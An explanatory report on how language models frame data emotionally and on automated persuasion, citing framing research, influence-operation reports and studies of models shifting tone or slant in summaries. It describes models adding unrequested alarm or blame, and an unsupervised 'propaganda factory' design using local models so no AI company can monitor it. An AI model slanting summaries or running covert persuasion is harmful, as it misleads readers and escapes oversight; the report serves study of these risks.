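# AI systems that interpret data and frame it emotionally, and the risk of automated persuasion

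## How a machine turns data into a framed message

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to interpret and write language. Many can now also read tables, charts and photographs. A user can give one a crime table, an opinion poll or a news report and, within seconds, get back a paragraph interpreting it. The wording may be dry, or it may frighten, calm or anger readers, whether or not the user asked for that.

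Interpreting data and presenting them with emotion used to require a person. Newspapers, charities and governments have long employed people to do this, as have propagandists, who organise communication to advance a political cause, often by selecting facts and appealing to emotion. The worry about automated persuasion is that software can now do the whole job cheaply. Assessing that worry requires some vocabulary, most of which predates the software, and an understanding of where slant can enter the process.

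### What framing is

Much later work starts from the definition of framing in Entman's *Framing* (1993). A writer frames a subject by selecting some aspects and making them more salient (easier to notice, remember or find meaning in), so that the text favours one reading. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, name its causes, make a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge, and American support for the other side as the remedy. A frame need not include all four elements, and many sentences include none.

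What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's occupation of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions with war probably later. Politicians in both camps had tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation, so the coverage left it out and few readers could consider it. Even so, a frame in a text does not always influence readers, who bring their own ideas and may overlook an emphasised point that clashes with them.

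Researchers separate equivalence framing, which puts the same fact in different words, from emphasis framing, which brings forward different facts about the same subject.

The classic equivalence experiment is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. For 152 of the students, one programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another 155 students read the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die for certain, while under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody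 would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option. The programmes are identical across the two versions, and within each version both options have the same expected result, since a third of 600 is 200.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people value risky outcomes. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the wording affects their choice by moving that point. Each further unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. Saving 200 lives therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the certain option. Losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble.

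Entman cites an example of emphasis framing from survey research by Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock. A majority of the American public supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, but a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Civil liberties and public health are both real considerations, not two wordings of the same one.

Scholars disagree about whether the second kind should be called framing. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, argue that Entman's definition is too loose, because almost any difference between two messages would count as a difference of frame. If one message moves readers more, that may be because it contains the better argument. They would prefer that researchers return to equivalence framing, where the information stays fixed.

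*Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) offers two good replies to this objection. First, politicians and journalists do not confine themselves to logically equivalent rewordings, so a field that studied only those would miss most political speech. Second, equivalent wordings are less equivalent than they look. A speaker who reports that two-thirds of voters back a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, gives the audience a hint about the speaker's own position. Machines do both kinds of framing, so this report covers both. The objection is still useful when an experiment finds that an emotional version of a text persuaded more people than a plain one, as a reminder to check whether the two versions contained the same facts.

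### From table to paragraph

To turn data into a message, a system reads the input, selects what matters in it, infers a cause or significance, and chooses tone and words. Everything before the wording is the interpretation step. Analysts separate these stages for convenience. A model that summarises a chart usually produces its text in one continuous run, a fragment of a word at a time, and nobody can watch it stop selecting and start inferring. An outsider can only compare outputs and work back to where they diverge. "Infer meaning" is also shorthand, for producing a statement of what the data imply, whether or not the system understands them.

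Reading data from a clean table is nearly mechanical, but errors still happen. In *How Data Narratives Go Wrong*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) classified the faults in 700 claims and charts from fact-checkers' files, earlier research datasets and contentious websites. The most common fault, found in 20.2 percent of the items, was a misstated, miscalculated or misattributed number. The researchers chose sources where faults were likely and did not single out machine writing, so the figure is not an error rate for LLMs. But their account of where data stories go wrong applies to machine authors as well as human ones.

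With raw data, the reading step also includes deciding how to clean the records, which cases to drop and what to compare. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents, LLMs that run their own analyses with software tools, received the same data but opposing personas. Agents with anti- and pro-immigration personas reached systematically different conclusions on whether immigration affects support for welfare. Their reported Z statistics, which measure how far a result is from what chance would produce, differed by 5.7 between the two camps, compared with 0.6 between human researchers of opposing views. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

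These analyses were defensible, and *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes the conflicting conclusions of its AI analysts the same way. A reader who receives only the finished paragraph cannot tell that a different persona would have produced a different number, and checking the paragraph against the number it was based on would reveal no error.

Selection is easier to see. A model that summarises a chart has to choose a starting year, a comparison and a feature of the line to describe. Fu and colleagues found the familiar trick of choosing a narrow window that shows the wanted trend. They also found the opposite, which they call scope dilution, where a present problem is set against such a large background that it seems to disappear. For example, a writer might measure today's warming against geological time.

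In *From Charts to Fair Narratives*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) found that a country's name could change which feature of a chart a model emphasized. They removed country names from charts, then told the model which country each chart described and asked for a summary and an opinion. One chart showed unemployment declining overall, with small fluctuations. When the prompt named Australia, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, emphasized the decline and credited the government. When the prompt named South Sudan, the model emphasized the fluctuations and called them "alarming".

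Inference adds claims that go beyond the data, including praise, blame and causal explanations. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received a chart of rising charity numbers and was told that the country was the United Kingdom. Asked for an opinion, it wrote that the rise reflected a growing commitment to social good. That may be right, but tax rules or a change in registration could also raise the count, and the chart could not show which explanation was correct. Fu and colleagues list the post-hoc fallacy, the assumption that one thing caused another because it came first, among the recurring faults.

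The last step is choosing the tone and words. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, a steady increase becomes a "surge". In *Same Chart, Different Story*, Rahman, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the chart the same and changed only the social group named in the prompt. One chart showed internet use growing, with a dip at the end. The text about high-income people described the growth as "highly positive" and the dip as "minor", while the text about low-income people described the growth as "albeit imperfect" and said the dip "tempers the momentum". Most of the 12 models they tested failed their consistency test on most of the attributes they varied.

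However, a difference between two outputs is weak evidence of slant on its own. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that models produced different results when given the same analysis task several times with the same settings. Some of the difference between any two summaries will be this kind of noise, so repeated differences that lean the same way are better evidence of slant.

### Three true stories about burglary

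In an invented example, a town of 100,000 people had 80 burglaries five years ago, 40 last year and 50 this year.

A neutral version might read: "The town had 50 burglaries this year, up from 40 last year and down from 80 five years ago. That is one for every 2,000 residents."

An alarming message reads, "Burglaries have jumped 25 percent in a single year. The town now suffers nearly one a week. Will your street be next?"

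A reassuring version could read, "Burglary is down by more than a third in five years. The town had just one for every 2,000 residents this year, and the great majority of households had none at all."

Every statement in the three versions is true. The differences enter at these points:

| Step | Neutral | Alarming | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | All figures correct | All figures correct | All figures correct |
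| Selection | All three counts, plus the rate per resident | The one-year rise; leaves out the 80 and the size of the town | The five-year fall and the rate; leaves out the 40 |
| Inference | None | The danger is growing and may reach the reader | The town has become safer and the risk is small |
| Tone and words | "up from", "down from" | "jumped", "suffers", a question aimed at the reader | "just", "none at all" |

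The framing here is mostly emphasis framing, through the choice of baseline, with some equivalence framing. A 25 percent rise, ten more burglaries, and one more burglary per 10,000 residents all describe the same change, but only the first sounds newsworthy.

True versions can differ in how well the data support them. If burglaries happen independently of one another at a steady rate, the gap between two yearly counts will typically be about the square root of their sum. For 40 and 50 that is 9.5, and chance alone would produce a gap of ten or more nearly three times in ten. For 80 and 50 the typical gap is about 11, and chance would produce a gap of 30 or more less than once in a hundred times. On these numbers, the data support the reassuring trend better, even though its author hid a rise that residents might fairly want to know about. Readers could not learn this from any of the three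 versions, including the neutral one.

The first three versions only define a problem or deny that there is one. Entman's other functions require another fact. If the council had cut night patrols in the spring, a fourth version could report the cut in one sentence and the 25 percent rise in the next, then quote a resident who wants the patrols back. This would give readers a cause, a culprit and a remedy without asserting that the cut caused the rise.

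Besides data about the world, a system can take in data about its audience, such as a person's age, neighbourhood, reading history or earlier remarks in a conversation. It can use these to choose which true version of the burglary figures to send to whom. It might send the 25 percent rise to a homeowner who has been reading about locks, and the five-year fall to somebody thinking of buying a house in the town. Cacciatore and colleagues hold that a frame takes effect only in people who already have a mental pattern that matches it. If so, knowing something about the reader helps whoever picks the frame, though the theory gives no estimate of how much.

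### Fabrication, manipulation and fair appeals to feeling

Fabrication means stating something false. In the invented town, "burglaries have doubled" would be a fabrication, while "burglaries have jumped 25 percent" frames a real number. A message can do both, since a false claim can be framed as easily as a true one.

The distinction matters for anyone who hopes to catch misleading messages by checking facts. Fu and colleagues examined fact-checkers' files, which were mostly stand-alone claims, and found a wrong or misattributed number in 35.0 percent of the items. In their sample from websites that dispute the scientific consensus on climate and vaccines, wrong numbers were a smaller part of the problem. Selective reasoning was especially common there, appearing in 24.4 percent of the items, often with valid data and real sources. A checker who goes through such a text sentence by sentence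 may find nothing to correct, and the alarming burglary message would pass the same check.

The border between harsh judgment and misdescription is not perfectly sharp. Rahman and colleagues show GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, describing a decline in youth unemployment after 2007 as "substantial improvement" when the prompt named White youth. When the prompt named Black youth, the model described the identical line as a "lack of meaningful progress". That phrase could be a harsh judgment of a modest fall or a plain misdescription of a line that went down.

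Persuasion is communication that changes what people believe, feel or do. Most of it is harmless and much of it is useful, as when doctors persuade patients to take their pills. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or getting around their judgment. Both can involve true or false claims, because someone can persuade others of a claim they mistakenly believe, or manipulate them using only facts.

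Philosophers have long disagreed about whether appeals to emotion are manipulative. Seneca thought that reason stays in control only while it is kept separate from the passions. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher George Campbell replied that the passions serve reason and help people accept the truth, though he admitted that they also help people accept falsehoods. Campbell seems closer to right. If a river is about to flood a street, a warning that frightens residents gives them a more accurate grasp of their situation than a table of water levels would, because the fear fits the danger and is relevant to the decision they have to make. An appeal to emotion goes wrong when the feeling is out of proportion to the facts, is irrelevant to the question, or replaces evidence the audience needs.

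One rough check is whether a message would keep its force if readers could see how it was put together. The flood warning would. The alarming burglary story would lose much of its force once readers learned about the 80, a number its author had and left out. The check is harder to apply when a machine writes the message, since there may be no author who left anything out on purpose. The user may have asked for a summary and passed on the result. Readers are misled just as much either way, but "manipulation" fits better when somebody chose the slant, or knew of it and let it stand.

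### Units for a change of mind

Persuasion experiments compare people who received a message with a control group that received none or read something unrelated. The attitude shift is the difference between the groups afterwards, and researchers report it in one of two units.

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. In the disease problem, 72 percent of people chose the certain option under one wording and 22 percent under the other, a gap of 50 percentage points. That experiment compared only the two wordings and had no untreated group. If support for a policy is 40 percent in the control group and 45 percent among people who read a message, the shift is 5 percentage points, but the percent change is 12.5 percent. Fu and colleagues include failing to specify which of the two measures a figure uses among the ways that data stories mislead. Many studies also ask people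 to rate their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and report movement along it as percentage points. A 5-point shift on such a scale can mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. It does not mean that five people in a hundred changed sides.

The standard deviation measures how widely opinions spread around their average. Dividing a shift in opinion by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. Suppose the control group averages 50 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 20, and readers of a message average 54. The shift is 4 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the exact middle of the control group past about 8 percent of its members. When people nearly all agree to begin with, the standard deviation is small, so the same 4-point shift produces a larger result.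 With a standard deviation of 10, it would be 0.4 standard deviations.

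## Why automatic framing might make propaganda more powerful

Propagandists framed events long before they had computers, so automating the work does not necessarily give them more power. The argument that it does rests on several claims. Framing an event now costs almost nothing, so a propagandist can frame it differently for many audiences, measure how each reacts, and adjust the next version. Fact-checkers have trouble with the result because every fact in it may be true. Readers do not recognise the slant as advocacy when it is part of a summary or an assistant's answer. Each claim could be false, but a propagandist might gain from one even if another failed.

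Generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence operations, which are coordinated campaigns to sway a public while hiding who runs them or how they work. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, separates this from whether the operations change public opinion, which is still an open question. Public discussion often merges the two. For example, Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that AI was making foreign disinformation "far more effective" and supported this with a remark by Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, about efficiency, speed and scale. Those are improvements in making and delivering messages, and they don't show whether the messages affect readers.

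### Writing at almost no cost

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, made the cost argument early, and with a formula. Suppose a writer earns *w* an hour and produces *H* posts in that time, so that each post costs *w*/*H*. With a model, a person only has to read drafts and throw out the bad ones. If that person reads *R* drafts an hour, each draft costs *c* to generate, and a fraction *p* of the drafts are usable, then a usable post costs (*c* + *w*/*R*)/*p*. When *c* is negligible, the model is cheaper as long as

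*R*/*H* > 1/*p*.

If a fifth of an AI system's drafts are usable, using them saves labor only if a person can read more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. Someone paid $20 an hour who writes ten posts an hour produces them for $2 each. If that person instead reviews 100 drafts an hour, each usable post costs $1 when a fifth of the drafts are usable and 22 cents when nine-tenths are.

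Most of the remaining cost is the wage of the person who reads the drafts. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, argues that a campaign can now run without that person too. Olejnik's plain-language account, *AI propaganda factories* in TechLetters, describes the design. One model writes in an assigned persona and another scores the drafts. A controller posts those that pass and keeps a log to avoid repetition, while an optimiser records what worked. A human sets the aims, and the system can then run unsupervised. It uses ordinary hardware and small open-weight models, which anyone can download, so no AI company can monitor it or cut it off.

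Olejnik tested the writing and scoring parts. Four small models, playing eight political personas, wrote 11,520 replies to threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The personas stayed consistent, and the choice of persona affected the replies more than the choice of model. When a model had to answer a counter-argument, its replies became more extreme. But a version of one of the four tested models did all the scoring. The experiment is decent evidence that models can produce such replies unattended, but Olejnik did not measure whether the replies would persuade anybody.

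Olejnik also expected serious operators to avoid hosted models such as ChatGPT, because the companies that run these models can detect and ban users. Some operators have used hosted models anyway. DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists drafted campaign doctrine with Claude. These cases do not show that operators rarely use local models, since AI companies can only report on their own users.

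In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) gave a name to the fear of mass-produced propaganda. They define slopaganda as unwanted AI-generated content, or "slop", that somebody spreads to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They argue that it exceeds older propaganda by orders of magnitude in scale, scope and speed, and that it can also target individuals. Their definition excludes a single fake image from a famous account, however much attention it gets. Journalists use the word more loosely. EBU Spotlight's *Slopaganda*, for example, applies it to Iranian AI memes that mock Donald Trump.

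One objection is that propagandists could already hire writers cheaply. Klincewicz and colleagues themselves describe how Sinclair, an American broadcasting company, sent its local television stations a single script, which presenters in distant cities read word for word. Sinclair's advantage was that it owned stations whose viewers trusted the presenters.

But cheap writing also made campaigns easier to detect. Networks of fake accounts posted identical text, and Goldstein and colleagues describe how a Russian front website came under suspicion after its invented journalists plagiarised one another. A model can write a new version every time. In *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) studied people who make such content in India and people who defend against it in Taiwan. They found that AI helped most with working across languages and formats and with evading detection.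 So AI's ability to vary and translate text may matter more than the wages it saves. Olejnik suspects, however, that a persona that never wavers could reveal that a machine is behind it.

### The shortage of attention

A more damaging reply is that attention has always been scarcer than text. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described this problem in 1971 for managers, who received more long reports than they could read, so another report did not make them better informed. Voters are in the same position with news and social media. If every campaign produces ten times as many messages, voters still have the same number of hours, so the average message gets a tenth of the attention.

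Klincewicz and colleagues agree that attention is scarce but draw a different conclusion. Alarming content, threats and conspiracy theories attract more attention than other material, and a model can produce them endlessly. Repetition may also help, because people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. The researchers add that tiny effects can decide close elections when a campaign influences many people.

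That last step depends on reach. In an election with a million voters and a margin of 2,000 votes, 1,000 people changing sides would produce a tie. A campaign that reaches everybody has to convert one voter in a thousand to do this, while a campaign that reaches one voter in a hundred has to convert one in ten of them.

Some recent cases fit the sceptics' view. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a fake research institute and listed real experts without their consent, but its posts reached few people. In *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, the company Two Six Technologies analysed pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X and found that operators used AI to seem more human and to translate, rather than to flood the platform.

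If attention and trust are the scarce resources, automatic framing is most useful to those who already have them: governments, parties, broadcasters and popular influencers. The scarcity argument is therefore much less reassuring about a ruling party with a television channel than about an unknown troll.

Propaganda may also work without persuading people. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with two Clemson University researchers who tracked 11 planted Russian stories about the Ukrainian president. On average, each story made up about 8 percent of the conversation about him on X in the week after it appeared. The researchers thought the aim was to change what people talked about, regardless of what they believed. The stories were fabricated and influencers helped spread them, so they are better evidence for the value of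 distribution than for the value of easy framing.

### A different version for every audience

An AI model could tailor an article to far more kinds of reader than a newsroom could. A website that sorts its visitors into six age groups, fifty regions and ten interests has 3,000 kinds of reader, and no newsroom could write a version for each. Goldstein and colleagues expected this kind of tailoring to become possible, but they said its value depends on whether the tailored versions are more persuasive than a single article, or a few, by a human writer.

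In *AI in Precision Persuasion*, a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, Haiduchyk, Shevtsov and Bergmanis-Korāts (2024) simulated a campaign around European farmers' protests. They concluded that limited data about an audience was enough to generate what they judged to be "powerful messages" for a narrow group.

People have overestimated this kind of persuasion before. After the 2016 American election, many believed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had swung votes with psychologically targeted advertising. Klincewicz and colleagues call that panic unjustified, but they think current tools make such influence more realistic.

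Audiences also choose their sources. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes influence in American media moving from institutions to individuals with their own newsletter or podcast followings. A message written for a particular homeowner still has to reach that person through an advertisement or somebody they follow. Advocates of tailoring also tend to overlook that people most easily accept messages that fit what they already believe. Such messages may harden opinions or bring supporters out to vote, which can be valuable, but they will not produce many converts.

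### Learning from reactions

Influence operations have long tested material on one platform before spreading it on others. Automation would make this testing continuous. Software would publish several versions of a message, count the responses to each, drop the weak versions and write variations on the best. Goldstein and colleagues raised the possibility of training a model directly on clicks or other signs of influence.

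The loop needs viewers, so the shortage of attention limits it too. Suppose that 5 percent of viewers click on one version of a message and 5.5 percent on another. By the usual statistical standards, a campaign needs about 31,000 viewers for each version to distinguish that difference from chance. Running the test separately in 3,000 audience groups would take nearly 190 million viewers. A campaign can pool its results across groups, but then it learns what works on people in general and loses part of the benefit of tailoring.

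Clicks are also a poor measure of opinion. People click on things that amuse or disgust them, so a system that maximises clicks may entertain people without changing anyone's mind.

The argument would be stronger if systems had better signals of how people react. The Emotional AI Lab argues in *AI Propaganda Isn't Just a Content Problem* that the greater danger is not any single message but systems that profile people's emotions, first from their behaviour on social media and later from their faces, voices and bodily signals. Its case for profiling faces, voices and bodily signals rests on two scenarios set in an invented country. Conversation gives more immediate feedback. When someone arguing with a chatbot states an objection, the next reply can address it without needing 31,000 viewers. Experiments have measured opinion shifts after such conversations, so this part of the claim can already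 be tested.

### Slant made of true facts

A fact-checker can only add the missing context to a message like the alarming burglary story, and the propagandist can fairly reply that nothing in the message was false. Klincewicz and colleagues give a starker example. A news site can report crimes by white people as "crime" and crimes by Black people as "Black crime". Even if every report is accurate, readers learn from the labels to associate crime with Black people.

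They also cite Brandolini's law, a half-joking rule that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. The rule probably understates the effort needed to counter selective truth, because a checker must first work out what is missing.

But fact-checkers and political rivals have the same tools. A model that can find the most frightening start year in a table can also show the trend from other years, and can do this for every crime story published that morning. An honest side can't answer lies with lies, but it can choose which facts to emphasise, so automatic framing should favour the dishonest less than automatic lying does. The honest side's remaining disadvantage is reach, since people who saw the alarming version may never see the context.

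Platforms and AI companies often act against deception about who is speaking, without judging the content. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports a ban on accounts, probably from China, that posted about data centres raising household electricity prices. The company called the wider debate legitimate and objected to covert manipulation of it. This approach works against fake accounts, but not against a real newspaper or political party that frames true facts under its own name.

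### Slant in an assistant's answer

People can discount what a campaign leaflet says because they know somebody wants their vote, but when they ask an assistant to summarise a poll, they think they are using a tool. Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions now use chatbots to find information about elections. This is the most worrying link in the chain because these users have already given the chatbot the attention and some of the trust that a fake account has to win, so the scarcity argument has little force here.

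A slant can get into an answer in several ways. The company that trains the model can put it there, deliberately or by accident. A business that builds a product on the model can add hidden instructions, for example to summarise articles with a particular political leaning, a use that Goldstein and colleagues foresaw. Outsiders can plant material for the assistant to find. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes a fake American think tank that published more than 100 reports in little more than a week, apparently for that purpose. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a fake video about a Texas Senate candidate. Its argument that a chatbot can lend a story credibility that no social media post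 could match is a hypothesis about readers.

However, an assistant is easier to inspect than a rumour. Anyone can ask it the same question many times, change one word, and compare the answers, as researchers did with country names and social groups in chart summaries. Users can also switch to a competitor. Both checks weaken if the assistant adapts its answers to each user, because outsiders then can't see what a given person saw.

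### Health warnings and plain explanations

A health department that expects a heatwave may want to warn builders, parents of babies and old people who live alone, in a dozen languages, by the evening. In the past, it could afford only one leaflet. With automatic framing, it can tell builders to take shade and water breaks and warn parents not to leave babies in parked cars, with as much alarm as the danger warrants. Such departments often have an audience and some public trust but few writers, so they should be among the institutions that benefit most from cheap text.

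Some evidence suggests that chatbots can persuade people through conversation. Goldstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which talking to a chatbot made people more willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine. In *The Persuasion Machine*, Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discuss findings that chatbots can durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories by going through the evidence with people.

Explaining data may be the most common good use of these systems. A resident who receives the alarming burglary message can paste it into an assistant and ask what happened in earlier years and how many households one in 2,000 residents amounts to. The assistant can also rewrite the message to sound reassuring, which shows the resident how much of the alarm came from the wording and the choice of year.

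Klincewicz and colleagues suggest identifying people whose psychological profiles make them prone to misinformation and warning them before a misleading message arrives. These warnings would rely on the same profiling as the propaganda. The researchers want interventions to be transparent. A fair test would be whether recipients still welcomed the warning after learning why they had been chosen.

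### Evidence that would decide the matter

Reports that propagandists use AI show only that they find it useful or hope to. Testing the other steps in the argument requires comparisons, and those that test framing need to keep the facts the same.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing is almost free | Small teams publish varied text in many languages at a much lower total cost | Accounts, advertising and supervision still consume most of the budget |
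| More text brings more influence | Campaigns reach more real people after they automate, or change what those people discuss | Output rises while reach stays flat |
| Tailoring adds power | A version written for a reader shifts that reader's opinion more than the best general version does | The general version, or one written for somebody else, does as well |
| Feedback improves messages | Later versions shift opinion more than early ones among people new to the campaign | Later versions win more clicks but shift no more opinions |
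| True facts protect a slant | The false impression survives after readers see the missing context | Context repairs the impression as well as a correction repairs a false claim |
| Slant in an assistant goes unnoticed | Readers accept a slanted summary from an assistant but discount the same text from a campaign | Readers notice the slant, or discount both equally |

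## How often models add framing that the source did not have

An assistant can slant a text even when the user asked only for a summary and nobody intended to persuade. To measure this, researchers give models ordinary requests and compare the output with the input, a human version or a second output. The rates they report range from a few percent to more than half, largely because the studies count different things.

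### Changes of tone

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters CNN and NPR. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers defined the rate of framing change as the percentage of summaries whose label differed from their source's. This measures tone, which is narrower than framing in Entman's sense. For example, a summary that shifted the blame from one person to another in equally harsh words would count as unchanged.

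On reviews, three models changed the tone in 14.5 to 16 percent of summaries, while Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, did so in 34.5 percent. On interviews, all four fell between 21.9 and 26.2 percent. These totals combine summaries that gained a tone with summaries that lost one. Adding up the separate transitions that Alessa and colleagues report gives this breakdown, in percent of all summaries:

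| Model | Source | Any change | Tone added to a neutral source | Tone lost | Tone reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Reviews | 16.0 | 3.1 | 11.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Reviews | 14.5 | 2.9 | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reviews | 14.9 | 2.4 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | Reviews | 34.5 | 2.4 | 28.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Interviews | 24.8 | 11.5 | 13.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Interviews | 21.9 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 0.1 |
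| Llama-3.2-3B | Interviews | 22.1 | 9.7 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | Interviews | 26.2 | 9.9 | 15.5 | 0.8 |

Models most often changed the tone by removing it. In reviews, they mostly made praise neutral, which accounts for most of Phi-3-mini's high rate. They gave a neutral source a positive or negative tone in about 3 percent of review summaries and about 10 percent of interview summaries. The tone added to interviews was usually negative, so the interview figure is more relevant to the concern that models alarm people unprompted.

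The measured rate of framing changes is only as accurate as the sentiment labels. In one of the study's examples, a long review of a Samsung tablet, the customer called it "fun" and "useful" and praised the apps, but complained about the storage, battery and speakers and was returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentioned the apps and customisation, then the faults and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. But returning the tablet is a negative verdict, so the summary may be fair and the neutral label may be wrong.

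Alessa and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 Amazon reviews, and its ratings matched the customers' own stars, grouped into positive, neutral and negative, 92 percent of the time. But each comparison uses two labels, one for the source and one for the summary. If GPT-4o-mini mislabelled 8 percent of sources and, independently, 8 percent of summaries, about 15 percent of pairs would appear to change tone even if none had. Three of the four models had rates close to that on reviews, from 14.5 to 16 percent. The errors are probably not independent, since an ambiguous review tends to produce an ambiguous summary, so there should be fewer false alarms than this estimate. Even so, labelling error is likely to account for some of the change measured in those three models. Phi-3-mini's rate is too high to explain this way. The accuracy test covered only reviews, so the interview figures have less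 support.

The final version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) gives an average tone-change rate of 26.42 percent, up from 21.86 percent. The increase comes from two newer models, whose results Alessa and colleagues reported in replies to peer reviewers. Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, changed the tone of 27.8 percent of reviews and 45.9 percent of interviews. Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, changed 26.5 and 41.9 percent. Averaging these four rates with the original eight gives exactly 26.42 percent. The newer models changed tone more often than most of the older ones, but the replies do not break these changes down by direction. Stronger models have since replaced all six models tested.

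The same study measured one kind of selection by cutting each source into thirds and computing how closely the summary resembled each third. In the first version, 5.94 percent of summaries resembled the opening clearly more than the middle, and adding the two newer models raised the average to 10.12 percent. If a review opens with praise and the complaints come later, a summary that favors the opening would make the product look better, even if it used no loaded words.

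Asking a model to be neutral did not reliably help. One prompt told models to preserve the original sentiment and avoid framing bias. On reviews, it lowered Phi-3-mini's rate from 34.5 to 25.5 percent, left Llama-3-8B's roughly unchanged, and raised Llama-3.2-3B's from 14.9 to 24.0 percent. All 15 remedies the researchers tried on Llama-3.2-3B's review summaries increased its rate. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's account of the work, reports that no remedy was effective in every case.

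### Angles in one-sentence news summaries

A calmly worded summary can still promote an interpretation. Pastorino and Moosavi's *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) examined 15,499 summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC News articles, looking for this kind of framing. In the dataset they used, each article comes with a one-sentence summary written by a person. This is a severe test because a one-sentence summary has to leave out nearly everything in the article.

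A summary counted as "framed" if it presented the story through an identifiable interpretive lens, for example by assigning responsibility, choosing evaluative words or emphasising one side. In one example, the human writer reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages. The machine summary described South Africa as "hit by a growing scandal" over "meat products that contain animals", without naming the unexpected species that would justify the dramatic wording.

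Three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, voted on every summary, and the majority decided. To check this jury, a specialist in framing analysis labelled 320 of the summaries and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. Pastorino and Moosavi compared the two sets of labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

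The jury agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.616, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the items, that corresponds to agreement on about 81 percent of them. However, Pastorino and Moosavi do not report how often two experts agree when they label the same summaries separately, so a reader cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from the jury's errors and how much from the vagueness of the concept.

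The experts confirmed 77.8 percent of the jury's "framed" labels, and they found framing in 16.3 percent of the summaries that the jury had passed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these percentages to correct the totals. If the jury flags a share *q* of a system's summaries, the corrected rate is

0.778*q* + 0.163(1 − *q*) = 0.163 + 0.615*q*

After the correction, a system that the jury never flagged would still score 16.3 percent, and no system can score above 77.8 percent. The correction also shrinks a 10-point gap in the jury's votes to about 6 points. It assumes that the jury makes the same mistakes on every system, every topic and the human summaries, although the experts checked only machine-written summaries.

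The human writers also used framing, in about 53 percent of political summaries and 31 percent of health and science summaries. Among large models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama, nearly all framed political summaries more often than the human writers did, and many also did so on health and science, where readers might expect neutral summaries.

Smaller models often had lower framing rates than the human writers, but Pastorino and Moosavi warn against treating this as neutrality, because a garbled sentence may contain no interpretation to detect. Within a single family of models, the larger versions framed slightly less. Training seemed to matter more than size. Models with extra training on these BBC summaries had framing rates roughly 8 to 19 points lower than the same models without it.

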